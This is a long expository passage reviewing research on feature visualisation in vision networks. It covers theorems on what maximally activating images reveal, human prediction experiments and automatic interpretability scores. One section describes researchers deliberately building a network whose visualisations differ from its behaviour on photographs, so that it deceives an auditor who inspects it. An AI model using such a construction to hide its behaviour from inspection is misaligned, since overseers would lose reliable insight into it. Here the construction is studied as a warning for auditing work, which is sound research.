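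Typicality can be applied to a single image, which is typical if its log probability under $p$ is about what draws from $p$ usually have. But *What makes an image realistic?* classes the weak form of typicality as a necessary but not sufficient criterion. Being on the Gaussian shell is not sufficient either. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* notes that a generator can turn an input at exactly the right radius into an implausible image.

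The proxy works best for noise patterns, the failure that motivated it. The distribution of natural images, $p$, gives these patterns almost no probability, so a distribution concentrated on them has a very large divergence from $p$, and people cannot read them either. Among images that all look natural, the divergence mostly reflects how common their content is. Zhou and colleagues therefore used automatic image-quality scores and human raters instead of KL divergence in their experiments on a real vision model.

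## Theory: what a unit's most activating image can prove

Even a perfectly readable image that drives a unit as hard as possible is direct evidence about only one input. Researchers usually want to learn more from it, such as how the unit will respond to photographs they haven't tried. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for most kinds of function, including neural networks, a unit's most extreme images guarantee no better predictions than always guessing the middle of the range. They explained informally on their poster for ICML 2024, a machine learning conference, that knowing where a complex function peaks lets you predict little else about it.

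### The prediction task

Here, an image $x$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and $s(x)$ is the unit's activation on it, as before. The viewer receives the images with the lowest and highest activations, $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, and the activations themselves, $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$. This is often more than a viewer gets in practice, since gradient ascent may stop short of the true maximum and many explanations include no minimising image.

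The viewer then has to predict $s(x)$ for every other image. Geirhos and colleagues call any rule for doing this a decoder. A decoder can be a person or a program, with any amount of background knowledge. They consider three levels of prediction: the exact activation, the activation within a chosen error $\varepsilon$, and only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. They argue that if a viewer can't manage even the last of these, the viewer has gained no meaningful understanding of the unit from the images.

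One simple decoder ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint. It can never be wrong by more than half the range:

$$\left|s(x)-\frac{s_{\min}+s_{\max}}{2}\right|\le\frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{2}$$

The main theorem is that no decoder can guarantee an error smaller than half the unit's range. This holds for functions in general, neural networks, piecewise affine functions (made of linear pieces) and monotonic functions (which only go one way as their inputs rise). For every decoder and every unit in one of these classes, some unit in the same class has the same extremes, and the decoder is wrong about it by at least half the range on some image.

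The proof needs two units, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that have the same extremes but differ by the whole range on some image $x$. The decoder has the same information about both, so it makes the same prediction $g$ for both, and

$$|s_1(x)-s_2(x)|\le|s_1(x)-g|+|g-s_2(x)|.$$

The left-hand side is the whole range, so at least one of the two errors on the right is half the range or more.

### Two units with the same extremes

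The problem is easiest to see with an "image" of a single pixel, $x$. Unit A's activation rises slowly from 0 to 0.01 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.99, then steeply to 1 at $x=1$. Unit B's activation rises steeply from 0 to 0.99 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.01, then slowly to 1 at $x=1$. Both activations always increase with $x$, from a minimum of 0 at $x=0$ to a maximum of 1 at $x=1$, so the viewer gets the same information about both units.

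At $x=0.5$, unit A has an activation of about 0.005 and unit B about 0.995. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.495 for either unit, and any other guess has a larger error for one of them. Asking only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum doesn't help, because the correct answers for the two units are opposite on about 99 per cent of the interval. A responds to almost no inputs, while B responds to almost all of them. Both are simple enough that a network with two neurons can compute either one exactly.

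The theorem concerns a decoder's largest error on any image, but one bad prediction among billions may not matter. Geirhos and colleagues say they could prove the same results for average error, with constants that depend on the number of inputs, because the two measures are equivalent. The measures are equivalent for lists of numbers of a fixed length, but not for functions in general, which can differ a lot at one point and hardly at all on average. The choice of measure makes no difference in this example, because A and B differ by 0.98 on average over the interval.

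### What a viewer would have to know

Extra knowledge about the unit could rule out some of the alternatives, so Geirhos and colleagues went through a range of assumptions.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can predict the activation, exactly or within any chosen error | Can tell if it is closer to the maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
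| It is a neural network that fits some data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that, apart from special cases such as constant units, every unit in the class shares its extremes with another, and no decoder can be accurate on both. Some predictions may still be correct.

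An affine unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line, so the minimum and maximum points determine it, but with two pixels they are not enough. The units $0.99x_1+0.01(1-x_2)$ and $0.01x_1+0.99(1-x_2)$ both have their minimum when the first pixel is black and the second white, and their maximum when the colours are swapped. When both pixels are white, however, the first unit's activation is 0.99 and the second's is 0.01. The most activating image for an affine unit makes each pixel fully black or fully white, so it shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

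Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation might make affine units predictable. For example, if the objective includes a strong enough penalty on each pixel's squared distance from mid-grey, the optimal image differs from grey in proportion to the unit's weights, so the viewer can see which pixels matter most.

For convex units, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points, Geirhos and colleagues prove only that some error must be at least a quarter of the range. Convexity hardly helps in the worst case, although this bound could suggest otherwise. Unit A and the straight line $s(x)=x$ are both convex and have the same extremes, but they differ by 0.98 at $x=0.99$, so any decoder must be wrong by at least 0.49 on one of them.

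The remaining exception concerns the Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the activation can change. If no pixel changes by more than $t$, the activation changes by at most $Lt$. In the one-pixel example, with extremes at 0 and 1, the theorem's negative result applies whenever $L$ is 2 or more. If $L$ is 1.2, the viewer can be sure that the activation is closer to the minimum when $x$ is below about 0.42 and closer to the maximum when $x$ is above about 0.58, but can't be sure in between. Even a low $L$ leaves some images undecided, unless it is so low that the activation must follow a straight line between the extremes.

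Ordinary networks are unlikely to satisfy this condition, because they are vulnerable to adversarial examples. If changing each pixel by at most 4/255 can shift an activation by half its range, then $L$ is at least about 32 times that range.

### Worst cases and trained networks

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. The table has a row for networks that fit some data as well as possible, but the data can be anything. For example, if we draw $x$ at random and label it 1 with probability $A(x)$, unit A is the best predictor of the label. That row therefore does not show that training on photographs would ever produce such a unit.

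Geirhos and colleagues respond that their counterexamples are very simple functions, each from a large family of similar ones, rather than convoluted functions that training would never find. This fairly answers the charge that the examples are contrived, but a simple function can still be rare in trained networks. They acknowledge that how likely training is to produce such a function may depend on the training data. Estimating that likelihood would require understanding in detail which functions ordinary training produces, and they leave this as an open problem.

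People predict some units' responses better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorem, because for every unit on which a viewer succeeds there is another with the same extremes on which the viewer fails. But that other unit need not exist in any trained network, so people will mostly be right if trained units mostly behave as they expect. The theorem shows that confidence in these predictions has to come from knowledge about trained networks, because the images alone can't justify it.

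The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units that already had human interpretability scores. They started gradient ascent from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned from step to step. Units whose gradients turned less early on tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But how far the whole path strayed from a straight line had essentially no correlation with interpretability (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, and it is weaker still because only some of the measures they tried showed a correlation.

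Another possible reply is that understanding a unit need not mean predicting all its activations. For someone who only wants to know what activates a unit most, the maximising image is enough, however the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues accept that their definition of understanding doesn't match everyone's. But it does fit the common practice of looking at a picture and concluding that the unit is, say, a dog detector, since that is a claim about how the unit responds to other images.

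Geirhos and colleagues have also built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how the networks behave on natural images, and other researchers have shown that exemplars can be manipulated too. These deliberate constructions don't show how often ordinary training has the same result, but they matter to an auditor who did not train the model and can't assume that its developers had good intentions.

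Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful, but recommend it for exploration rather than confirmation. A picture can suggest that a unit responds to dogs, and the researcher can then test that idea on new images. The picture alone is poor evidence for the idea, because it would look the same if the unit responded quite differently to all other images.

### From one image to K photographs

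They also recommend always combining visualisations with other evidence, including dataset examples. But they say their theorems also apply to top-K dataset examples, because two simple functions can share five or ten peaks and still behave very differently near those peaks.

They do not give a full proof, but a simple example supports the claim. Suppose a researcher ranks 50,000 photographs by activation and shows the top nine. Units C and D have the same top nine, with activations from 8 to 10, but on all the other photographs C has an activation of 0 and D has 7.9. A large enough network could contain either unit, because it can fit any list of activations on a finite set of different images. The two units differ on ordinary photographs, so the difference can't be dismissed as something that happens only on strange pixel grids.

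The exemplars provide slightly more information than the maximum alone. No other photograph in the dataset can have an activation above 8, so if activations are never negative, a guess of 4 is wrong by at most 4. Without the ninth exemplar's activation, the best guess would be 5, with an error of up to 5. Showing more exemplars lowers this limit, but only slightly unless they include much weaker activations.

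If all nine exemplars show dogs, the viewer knows that every photograph in the dataset with an activation of 8 or more shows a dog. This does not prove that the unit responds to dogs in general. If the dataset has 5,000 photographs of dogs, the viewer has seen nine of them, and the other 4,991 could have any activation up to 8. The unit might respond to one breed or to a particular kind of collar.

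The framework of Zhou and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Their hard-constraint distribution is identical for any two units that exceed the threshold on the same images, however much the units' activations differ below it. Their soft distribution $q_\beta$ depends on the activation of every image, so anyone who knew $p$, $q_\beta$ and $\beta$ exactly could recover all the activations up to a single constant. A viewer who sees only a small set of samples, such as four images, knows far too little about $q_\beta$ to do this.

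Retrieval also measures the activation of every photograph in the dataset, which provides far more information than the top nine contain. If the dataset's 50,000 photographs are a random sample, a new photograph from the same source has a 9 in 50,001 chance of activating the unit more strongly than the ninth exemplar, ignoring ties. This guarantee applies to unseen images, but it depends on the ranking of all 50,000 photographs.

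Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove broader guarantees of this kind. They consider methods that choose a description for a unit from a finite list $C$ of concepts, by measuring how well each concept matches the unit on $n$ randomly sampled images. One measure is accuracy, the share of images on which the concept is present exactly when the unit is active. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured accuracy of every concept on the list is within

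$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy, and the concept that scores highest is within $2r$ of the best on the list. For 1,000 concepts, 50,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, $r$ is about 0.01, so the chosen concept is within about two percentage points of the best. With nine images $r$ would be 0.77, which is useless. The formula would not apply to nine exemplars anyway, because the researcher chose them for their high activations and not at random.

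This claim is weaker than those the impossibility theorems rule out and rests on different evidence, so it does not contradict them. It concerns average performance on images like those in the sample, and the best concept on the list may still be a poor description. Accuracy can also mislead, because if a unit counts as active on the top 5 per cent of images, a concept that appears in no image still scores 95 per cent.

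Recall, the share of a concept's images that activate the unit, is closer to what the exemplars don't show, but it is hard to estimate for rare concepts. A concept that appears in one image in 1,000 has only about 50 examples in a set of 50,000 images, and with a list of 1,000 concepts the margin of error on recall is then about 0.33. In simulations, Yan and colleagues also found that recall estimates were much less reliable than estimates of precision (the share of activating images that show the concept) for concepts this rare.

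Researchers can also show photographs from lower in the ranking. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which studies SAE features in GoogLeNet, warns against looking only at the top examples. It divides the range from 0 to a feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and samples images at random from each. This sampling would separate units A and B, because an activation of 0.5 occurs at $x\approx0.995$ for A and at $x\approx0.005$ for B.

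## Experiments in which people predict a unit's response

Since 2020, researchers have tested how well people can predict a unit's response by showing them images used to explain the unit and asking which of two new photographs activates it more. People usually choose correctly, and they do so more often when the explanatory images are photographs than when they are synthesised. But their scores fall sharply when the new photographs produce less extreme activations, and people can get some answers right with little understanding of the unit.

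### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues designed the task that most later studies adapted. On each trial, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that strongly activate a unit, and the other side shows nine that weakly activate it. Two new photographs, called query images, appear between them. One activates the unit very strongly and the other very weakly, and the participant has to pick the one that activates it strongly.

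Participants cannot answer "don't know", so someone who guesses blindly is right half the time. If we assume that participants either know the answer or guess blindly, an accuracy of $a$ means that they know the answer on a fraction $2a-1$ of trials. For example, an accuracy of 82 per cent would mean that they know it on 64 per cent of trials.

The units were channels of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, and the researchers averaged each channel's activation map to get a single response. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, and the researchers made the synthesised images with the method of Olah and colleagues. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also varied the number of reference images. The margins below are two standard errors.

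| References | Synthesised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One strong, second experiment | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

In the first experiment, accuracy without reference images was close to 50 per cent, so synthesised images clearly helped. Photographs, included only as a baseline, helped more in every comparison, which surprised the researchers. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

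Borowski and colleagues also found that experience with neural networks made no significant difference to people's scores, and that experts and lay people both did better with photographs. Accuracy was slightly, but not significantly, higher for units whose visualisations Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret than for units chosen at random. With only ten participants, this comparison is weak evidence that hand-picked visualisations are representative.

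### What a correct choice shows

Using photographs as references might seem unfair because the query images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that a test should use natural inputs because people mainly want to know how units behave on them. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for this purpose, but it doesn't show that synthesised images misrepresent the unit, because participants can match photographs by any shared feature, including ones that don't affect the activation.

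In the example of the bird and the branch, a participant who wrongly concludes that the unit responds to branches will still choose correctly whenever the strongly activating query image shows a bird on a branch and the other shows, say, a car. That participant could score 100 per cent. Olah and colleagues argued that synthesis prevents this mistake, but the forced-choice task can't test their argument, because participants can score equally well with the right or the wrong explanation.

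Borowski and colleagues also made the query images as easy to tell apart as the dataset allowed, choosing them from opposite ends of the ranking to find out how helpful the references could be at best. They warn that the results may not hold for less extreme images. When they looked at individual units, they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and they could not identify why.

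### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict the effect of an intervention, to test whether synthesized images isolate the causes of a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and covered part of it with a 90 by 90 pixel square, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They tried every position and kept the two versions with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw both and chose the one they thought activated the unit more.

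Recognising the kind of scene doesn't help here, because both versions show the same scene. If the unit responds to birds, covering the bird should lower the activation much more than covering the branch. Someone who thinks the unit responds to branches will choose the wrong version. So if synthesised images separate the bird from the branch and photographs don't, people shown synthesised images should do better.

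The researchers recruited 50 crowd workers for each of five conditions, and each worker answered 18 main trials on units from different parts of the network. Workers in four of the conditions saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit, and those in the fifth saw none. Depending on the condition, the references were synthesised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the patch that affected the unit's response most.

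Participants' accuracy was 67 ± 4 per cent with synthesised images (the abstract gives 68) and 60 ± 3 per cent without reference images. In the other three conditions, it was between 66 and 67 per cent. Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the rest.

People did better than chance without references because they could guess that a unit responds to the main object, or at least not to empty sky. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent, as would always choosing the version in which the square covered the less varied area. With references, people scored about four percentage points higher than either rule would have.

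This is evidence against a large causal advantage for synthesised images, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Each score has a margin of error of three to five points, so the data are compatible with a true difference of about five points in either direction.

The task may also be too insensitive to show a difference. The blurred photographs pointed participants to the most important patch but helped no more than ordinary photographs. Even the two first authors, who designed the task, scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers. Something other than the type of reference seems to have limited everyone's scores. The square had a fixed size and shape, so it may have covered only part of the relevant content, or other content as well. Participants also tended to do worse on pairs whose two versions had similar activations.

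Photographs lost their lead over synthesised images in the occlusion task. Much of their lead in the forced-choice task may have come from people matching whole scenes, but comparing the two experiments can't establish this, because the occlusion task was also much harder and left out the weakly activating references. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* later used the occlusion task with 191 participants to compare synthesis methods.

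### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, the model for which researchers had originally tuned the visualisation method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the task of choosing between two photographs to nine models. These included GoogLeNet, the 2015 network ResNet-50, the more recent ConvNeXt, and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. Some models were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others on 400 million images from the web.

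For each model, the researchers chose at least 84 units at random and collected answers from about 30 people per unit. They recorded more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. To make synthesised images comparable across networks, they stopped each optimisation based on the activation it had reached and automatically adjusted how strongly it favoured varied images. They did not synthesise images for the vision transformers because they thought one step of the available method was hard to justify.

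With photographs as references, people were about 80 per cent accurate for all nine models. Models that were larger or trained on more data were not easier to interpret, and the newest models did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than synthesised images for every network on which the researchers compared the two.

One of the networks was an adversarially robust ResNet-50, on which gradient ascent should produce fewer noise patterns. Synthesised images were substantially more helpful for this network than for the ordinary ResNet-50, and it scored significantly higher with them than every other network except GoogLeNet. So part of the problem with synthesised images seems to come from the network being explained, not only from the optimisation. Photographs were still far more helpful than synthesised images for the robust network.

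The researchers then made the query images less extreme for ResNet-50 and for a version trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to their captions. They kept the same references but took the strongly activating query image from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthesised images. With photographs, accuracy fell further when the query images came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

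The impossibility theorems allow this kind of failure, and in these two networks people's background knowledge made up for little of what the top images leave out. The units that were easiest to predict in the easy version, which tested the extremes, were not consistently the ones that stayed predictable in the harder version.

Testing people on moderately activating photographs could be unfair if these activate the unit for a different reason than the references do. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of high values, and inferred that the harder query images probably involve similar behaviour. But images with different contents can still produce a smooth distribution, since a polysemantic unit could give the same activation to a cat and a car. If the reason does change, the test is still fair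 to anyone who wants to use the top images to predict responses to ordinary photographs, because it shows that the top images are unsuitable for that purpose.

### A similarity score in place of participants

The 2023 study estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. To avoid this expense, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a calculation called the machine interpretability score.

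The calculation uses DreamSim, a model trained to agree with people about how similar two images look. Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating references, $E^-$ the weakly activating ones, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two query images. Write $f(q,E)$ for the average similarity between a query image and a set of references. For each query image, the difference

$$\Delta(q)=f(q,E^+)-f(q,E^-)$$

is high if the image looks more like the strong references than the weak ones. The probability of choosing correctly is then

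$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that determines how quickly the probability rises with the difference. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials with different query images. The researchers chose $\alpha$ using 5 per cent of the units from the human experiments, and it was the only number they fitted to those data.

The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82 across units, because human accuracy for each unit is a noisy estimate from about 30 answers.

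They also used the score to make predictions before collecting any human answers. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 from those that nobody had tested. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99, and the low-scoring ones 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. In a new experiment with 236 participants, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with random units in between. The correlation across the new units was 0.85. This is better evidence than the original correlation because the researchers made their predictions first.

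The score uses the unit's activations only to select images, and DreamSim compares only how those images look. If this is enough to predict human accuracy about as well as the noise allows, people may also be solving the task mostly by visual matching. It doesn't prove that they are, because people could also understand a unit whose exemplars look alike. But a high score by itself means only that the strong images look alike and differ from the weak ones.

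The researchers used the score to examine more than 70 million units in 835 models, most of them from a widely used public library. The average score per model ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about the same in most models, and much of the difference between averages came from how many units scored close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider layers tended to score higher, as did deeper layers, apart from a drop near the end of the network.

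Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data. Before training, when the weights were random, the average score was already above 0.5. Many units responded to colour, so their top photographs looked alike. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise. If so, a lower score may partly reflect more complex features, and not only units that mix unrelated content.

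The validation covers the human task with extreme query images, so the score has the same weaknesses as that task. It doesn't show whether people could do the task with less extreme photographs, or whether they would identify the content that drives the unit.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens (2025)* proposes other automatic measures, including how clear a unit's exemplars are and how many different concepts they seem to contain. It also compares these measures with human participants and reports that the measures often did better. They may therefore be useful for sorting images, but because they can outperform people, they can also overestimate what people will understand.

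### Neurons and learned directions

A person may fail to predict a polysemantic neuron simply because its top photographs have nothing in common. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether directions found by dictionary learning are easier. Dictionary learning finds a set of patterns that can be added together in different amounts to approximate a layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder is one way of doing this, but Colin and colleagues used a simpler method called non-negative matrix factorisation. If each row of a matrix $A$ contains the layer's activations for one image, the method looks for matrices $Z$ and $D$ without negative entries such that

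$$A\approx ZD^{\top}.$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction in the layer's activations, and the matching column of $Z$ records how much of it each image contains.

The researchers selected 80 neurons in ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those photographs. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. Participants did the forced-choice task with either neurons or the matching directions, and the references were always photographs. The researchers asked them to find the visual pattern that the references shared and pick the query image that also had it.

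Of the 481 people recruited for three experiments, 392 completed the task successfully, and only their answers were analysed. The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| ResNet50, weak references matched by subject | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| VGG16, weak references matched by subject | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

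People did significantly better with learned directions than with neurons in all three experiments, and their accuracy with directions was higher in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues also checked that the directions, though easier to predict, influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

The neuron result for ResNet50 is about four points below the 83 per cent of the 2023 study, but the units and the selection of photographs were not exactly the same. Colin and colleagues count the result as a replication.

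The choice of neurons or directions also affected which network seemed more interpretable. The two networks did not differ significantly when compared by neurons, but ResNet50 was ahead by 3.6 points when compared by directions. Colin and colleagues found that ResNet50's directions were spread across more neurons, which suggests more superposition. Comparing individual neurons may therefore make a network seem harder to understand just because its concepts don't line up with its neurons. The ranking of 835 models should be read with caution for this reason, although an exploratory test using the machine interpretability score showed no systematic difference between a layer's own units and SAE features.

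Participants predicted the activation of a learned direction, not the original neuron's, so the comparison does not show that dictionary learning explains the neuron. For each neuron, the researchers kept only the most common of ten directions in its top photographs, which may leave out other content to which a polysemantic neuron responds. They also learned each dictionary from a small set of photographs chosen for one neuron, and they say future work should test directions learned from all of a layer's activations. The result supports choosing different units to explain, but it leaves open how much of the network's behaviour these easier units cover.

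### Answers by elimination

In the original task, if the weak references all show monkeys and one of the query images is a monkey, the participant can choose the other image without knowing what the unit responds to. For the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore looked for weakly activating photographs with the same subjects as the strong ones, or at least related subjects. This did not make the task much harder overall, and accuracy for ResNet50's learned directions was slightly higher. After looking through the trials, the researchers concluded that they had only partly solved the problem.

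*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much elimination could contribute to scores. The study kept the weak references from the 2023 study but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. These photographs should give almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants who relied on them would score about 50 per cent.

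Participants scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (95 per cent interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (51.3 to 55.9). Knowing what a unit does *not* respond to gives some information about it, but much less than most people would infer from a score above chance.

The effect can also distort comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. Subtracting each network's baseline, as measured in the new experiment, leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order. This correction is rough, since participants who can use both kinds of reference may have less need for elimination. But a three-point difference between networks is too small to interpret when their baselines differ by more than six points.

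The elimination problem does not obviously explain why photographs beat synthesised images, because photographs also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strong reference and no weak ones. Scores for both kinds of image were much lower in that condition.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks in which participants had no wrong image to eliminate. In one, people saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the unit responded. In the other, they described the unit in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The units were SAE features that mattered for classifying ImageNet photographs.

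The study covers newer models than the earlier experiments did: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 (2025). These are foundation models, trained on large collections of images for use in many tasks. The researchers compared them with two vision transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, trained on labelled images. They analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

Each click was scored by how important the clicked region was to the feature's activation. RISE estimated this importance by covering random parts of the image many times and measuring how the activation changed. A click on a region of average importance scores 50, and a click on the most important spot scores 100. A second scoring of the same clicks used HSIC, another method that estimates importance by altering the image. The agreement score measures how similar people's descriptions of a feature were, as judged by a language model.

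| Model | Clicks, RISE | Clicks, HSIC | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People located features well above chance in every model, so explanatory images can help them do more than rule out a wrong answer. Among the models trained on labelled data, ViT-B is the closest in size to the foundation models, and it scored higher than all four of them. Its lead over DINOv3 depended on the scoring method, at 6.4 points with RISE but only 1.4 with HSIC. Switching to HSIC also put ViT-S below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

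Models whose features responded in small, well-defined regions tended to do better in both tasks, but with only six models it is hard to tell whether this caused the difference. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between interpretability and accuracy on ImageNet, but six models are also too few to rule out the moderate negative correlation seen across 835 models when interpretability was measured with the machine interpretability score.

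These tasks can't show whether photographs or synthesised images are more helpful, because every participant saw a synthesised image, nine photographs and heatmaps of the photographs together. The heatmaps also reduced the problem of accompanying content, since they could show that the feature responded to the bird and not the branch. The forced-choice evidence that photographs are more helpful therefore still comes from networks designed in 2022 or earlier.

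The descriptions are harder to score than the clicks. Colin and colleagues judged whether a description was plausible by using a CLIP model to compare it with the parts of the photographs where the feature responded most. A description could still score well by naming something that appears in those parts but that the feature does not represent, and they acknowledge that the comparison does not directly test what the feature represents.

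People's confidence is not a good substitute for such a test. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their clicks were least accurate by the RISE measure and their descriptions agreed least on that model.

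## Measurements of how networks process synthesised and natural images

A synthesised image may activate a unit through different earlier units than photographs do. Researchers can look for this difference by running both kinds of image through the network and comparing the activations in every layer. The unit's own activation and the experiments with people cannot show it.

### A unit with two routes

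Geirhos and colleagues built an extreme example by adding a few units to Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. They started with two of the network's output units, one for feathers, with activation $F$, and one for doughnuts, with activation $D$. They also trained a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for photographs and 0 for images from any stage of gradient ascent. The new unit's activation is

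$$A=\max(0,\,D-kE)+\max(0,\,F+kE-k),$$

where $k$ is a constant larger than $D$ or $F$ ever gets. For a photograph, $E=1$, so the first term is zero and $A=F$. For a synthesised image, $E=0$, so the second term is zero and $A=D$. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs and ignores doughnuts, but gradient ascent on it produces a picture of a doughnut.

The picture activates the unit, so it is faithful in the narrowest sense, but it is useless for predicting how the unit responds to photographs. When the researchers gave every output unit a misleading visualisation in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

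Nobody expects ordinary training to produce this circuit, but a milder version of the same problem could arise unintentionally. Training adjusts a network's responses to photographs without constraining its responses to most other images.

### Comparing activations in every layer

Geirhos and colleagues devised a check of whether visualisations activate similar units to natural images of the same class, and ran it on an unaltered Inception-V1. They used output units because each has a known class. If a visualisation of the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same earlier units as photographs of cats do, such as units for paws.

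They chose ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each with the method of Olah and colleagues. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, and the researchers kept only those that the network classified correctly. In each of 138 layers and sub-layers, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
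- a visualisation and a photograph of its class

The researchers compared pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all of a layer's values for each image from lowest to highest and then compares the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The largest layer has 802,816 values per image, and the researchers estimated that comparing all the validation photographs would take about 1,800 years, so they used a sample of the pairs even for the ten classes.

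Raw correlations are hard to compare between layers, because any two photographs may be fairly similar in one layer and not in another. The researchers therefore rescaled each layer so that same-class photographs score 1 and different-class photographs score 0:

$$\text{score}=\frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between a visualisation and a photograph of its class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average between photographs of the same class. As an invented example, suppose these are 0.32, 0.30 and 0.50 in some layer. The score is then $0.02/0.20=0.1$, which means that $r_{\text{vis}}$ is a tenth of the way from $r_{\text{diff}}$ to $r_{\text{same}}$.

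The score becomes unreliable where the two kinds of photograph pair hardly differ. If $r_{\text{same}}$ were 0.32 instead, an error of 0.01 in $r_{\text{vis}}$ would change the score by 0.5. The researchers left out the few layers where the difference was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve by averaging over seven neighbouring layers.

### Little resemblance until the last third

The score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for photographs of cats were about as similar to those for visualisations of "cat" as to those for photographs of flowers, aeroplanes or pizza. The score rose only in the last third.

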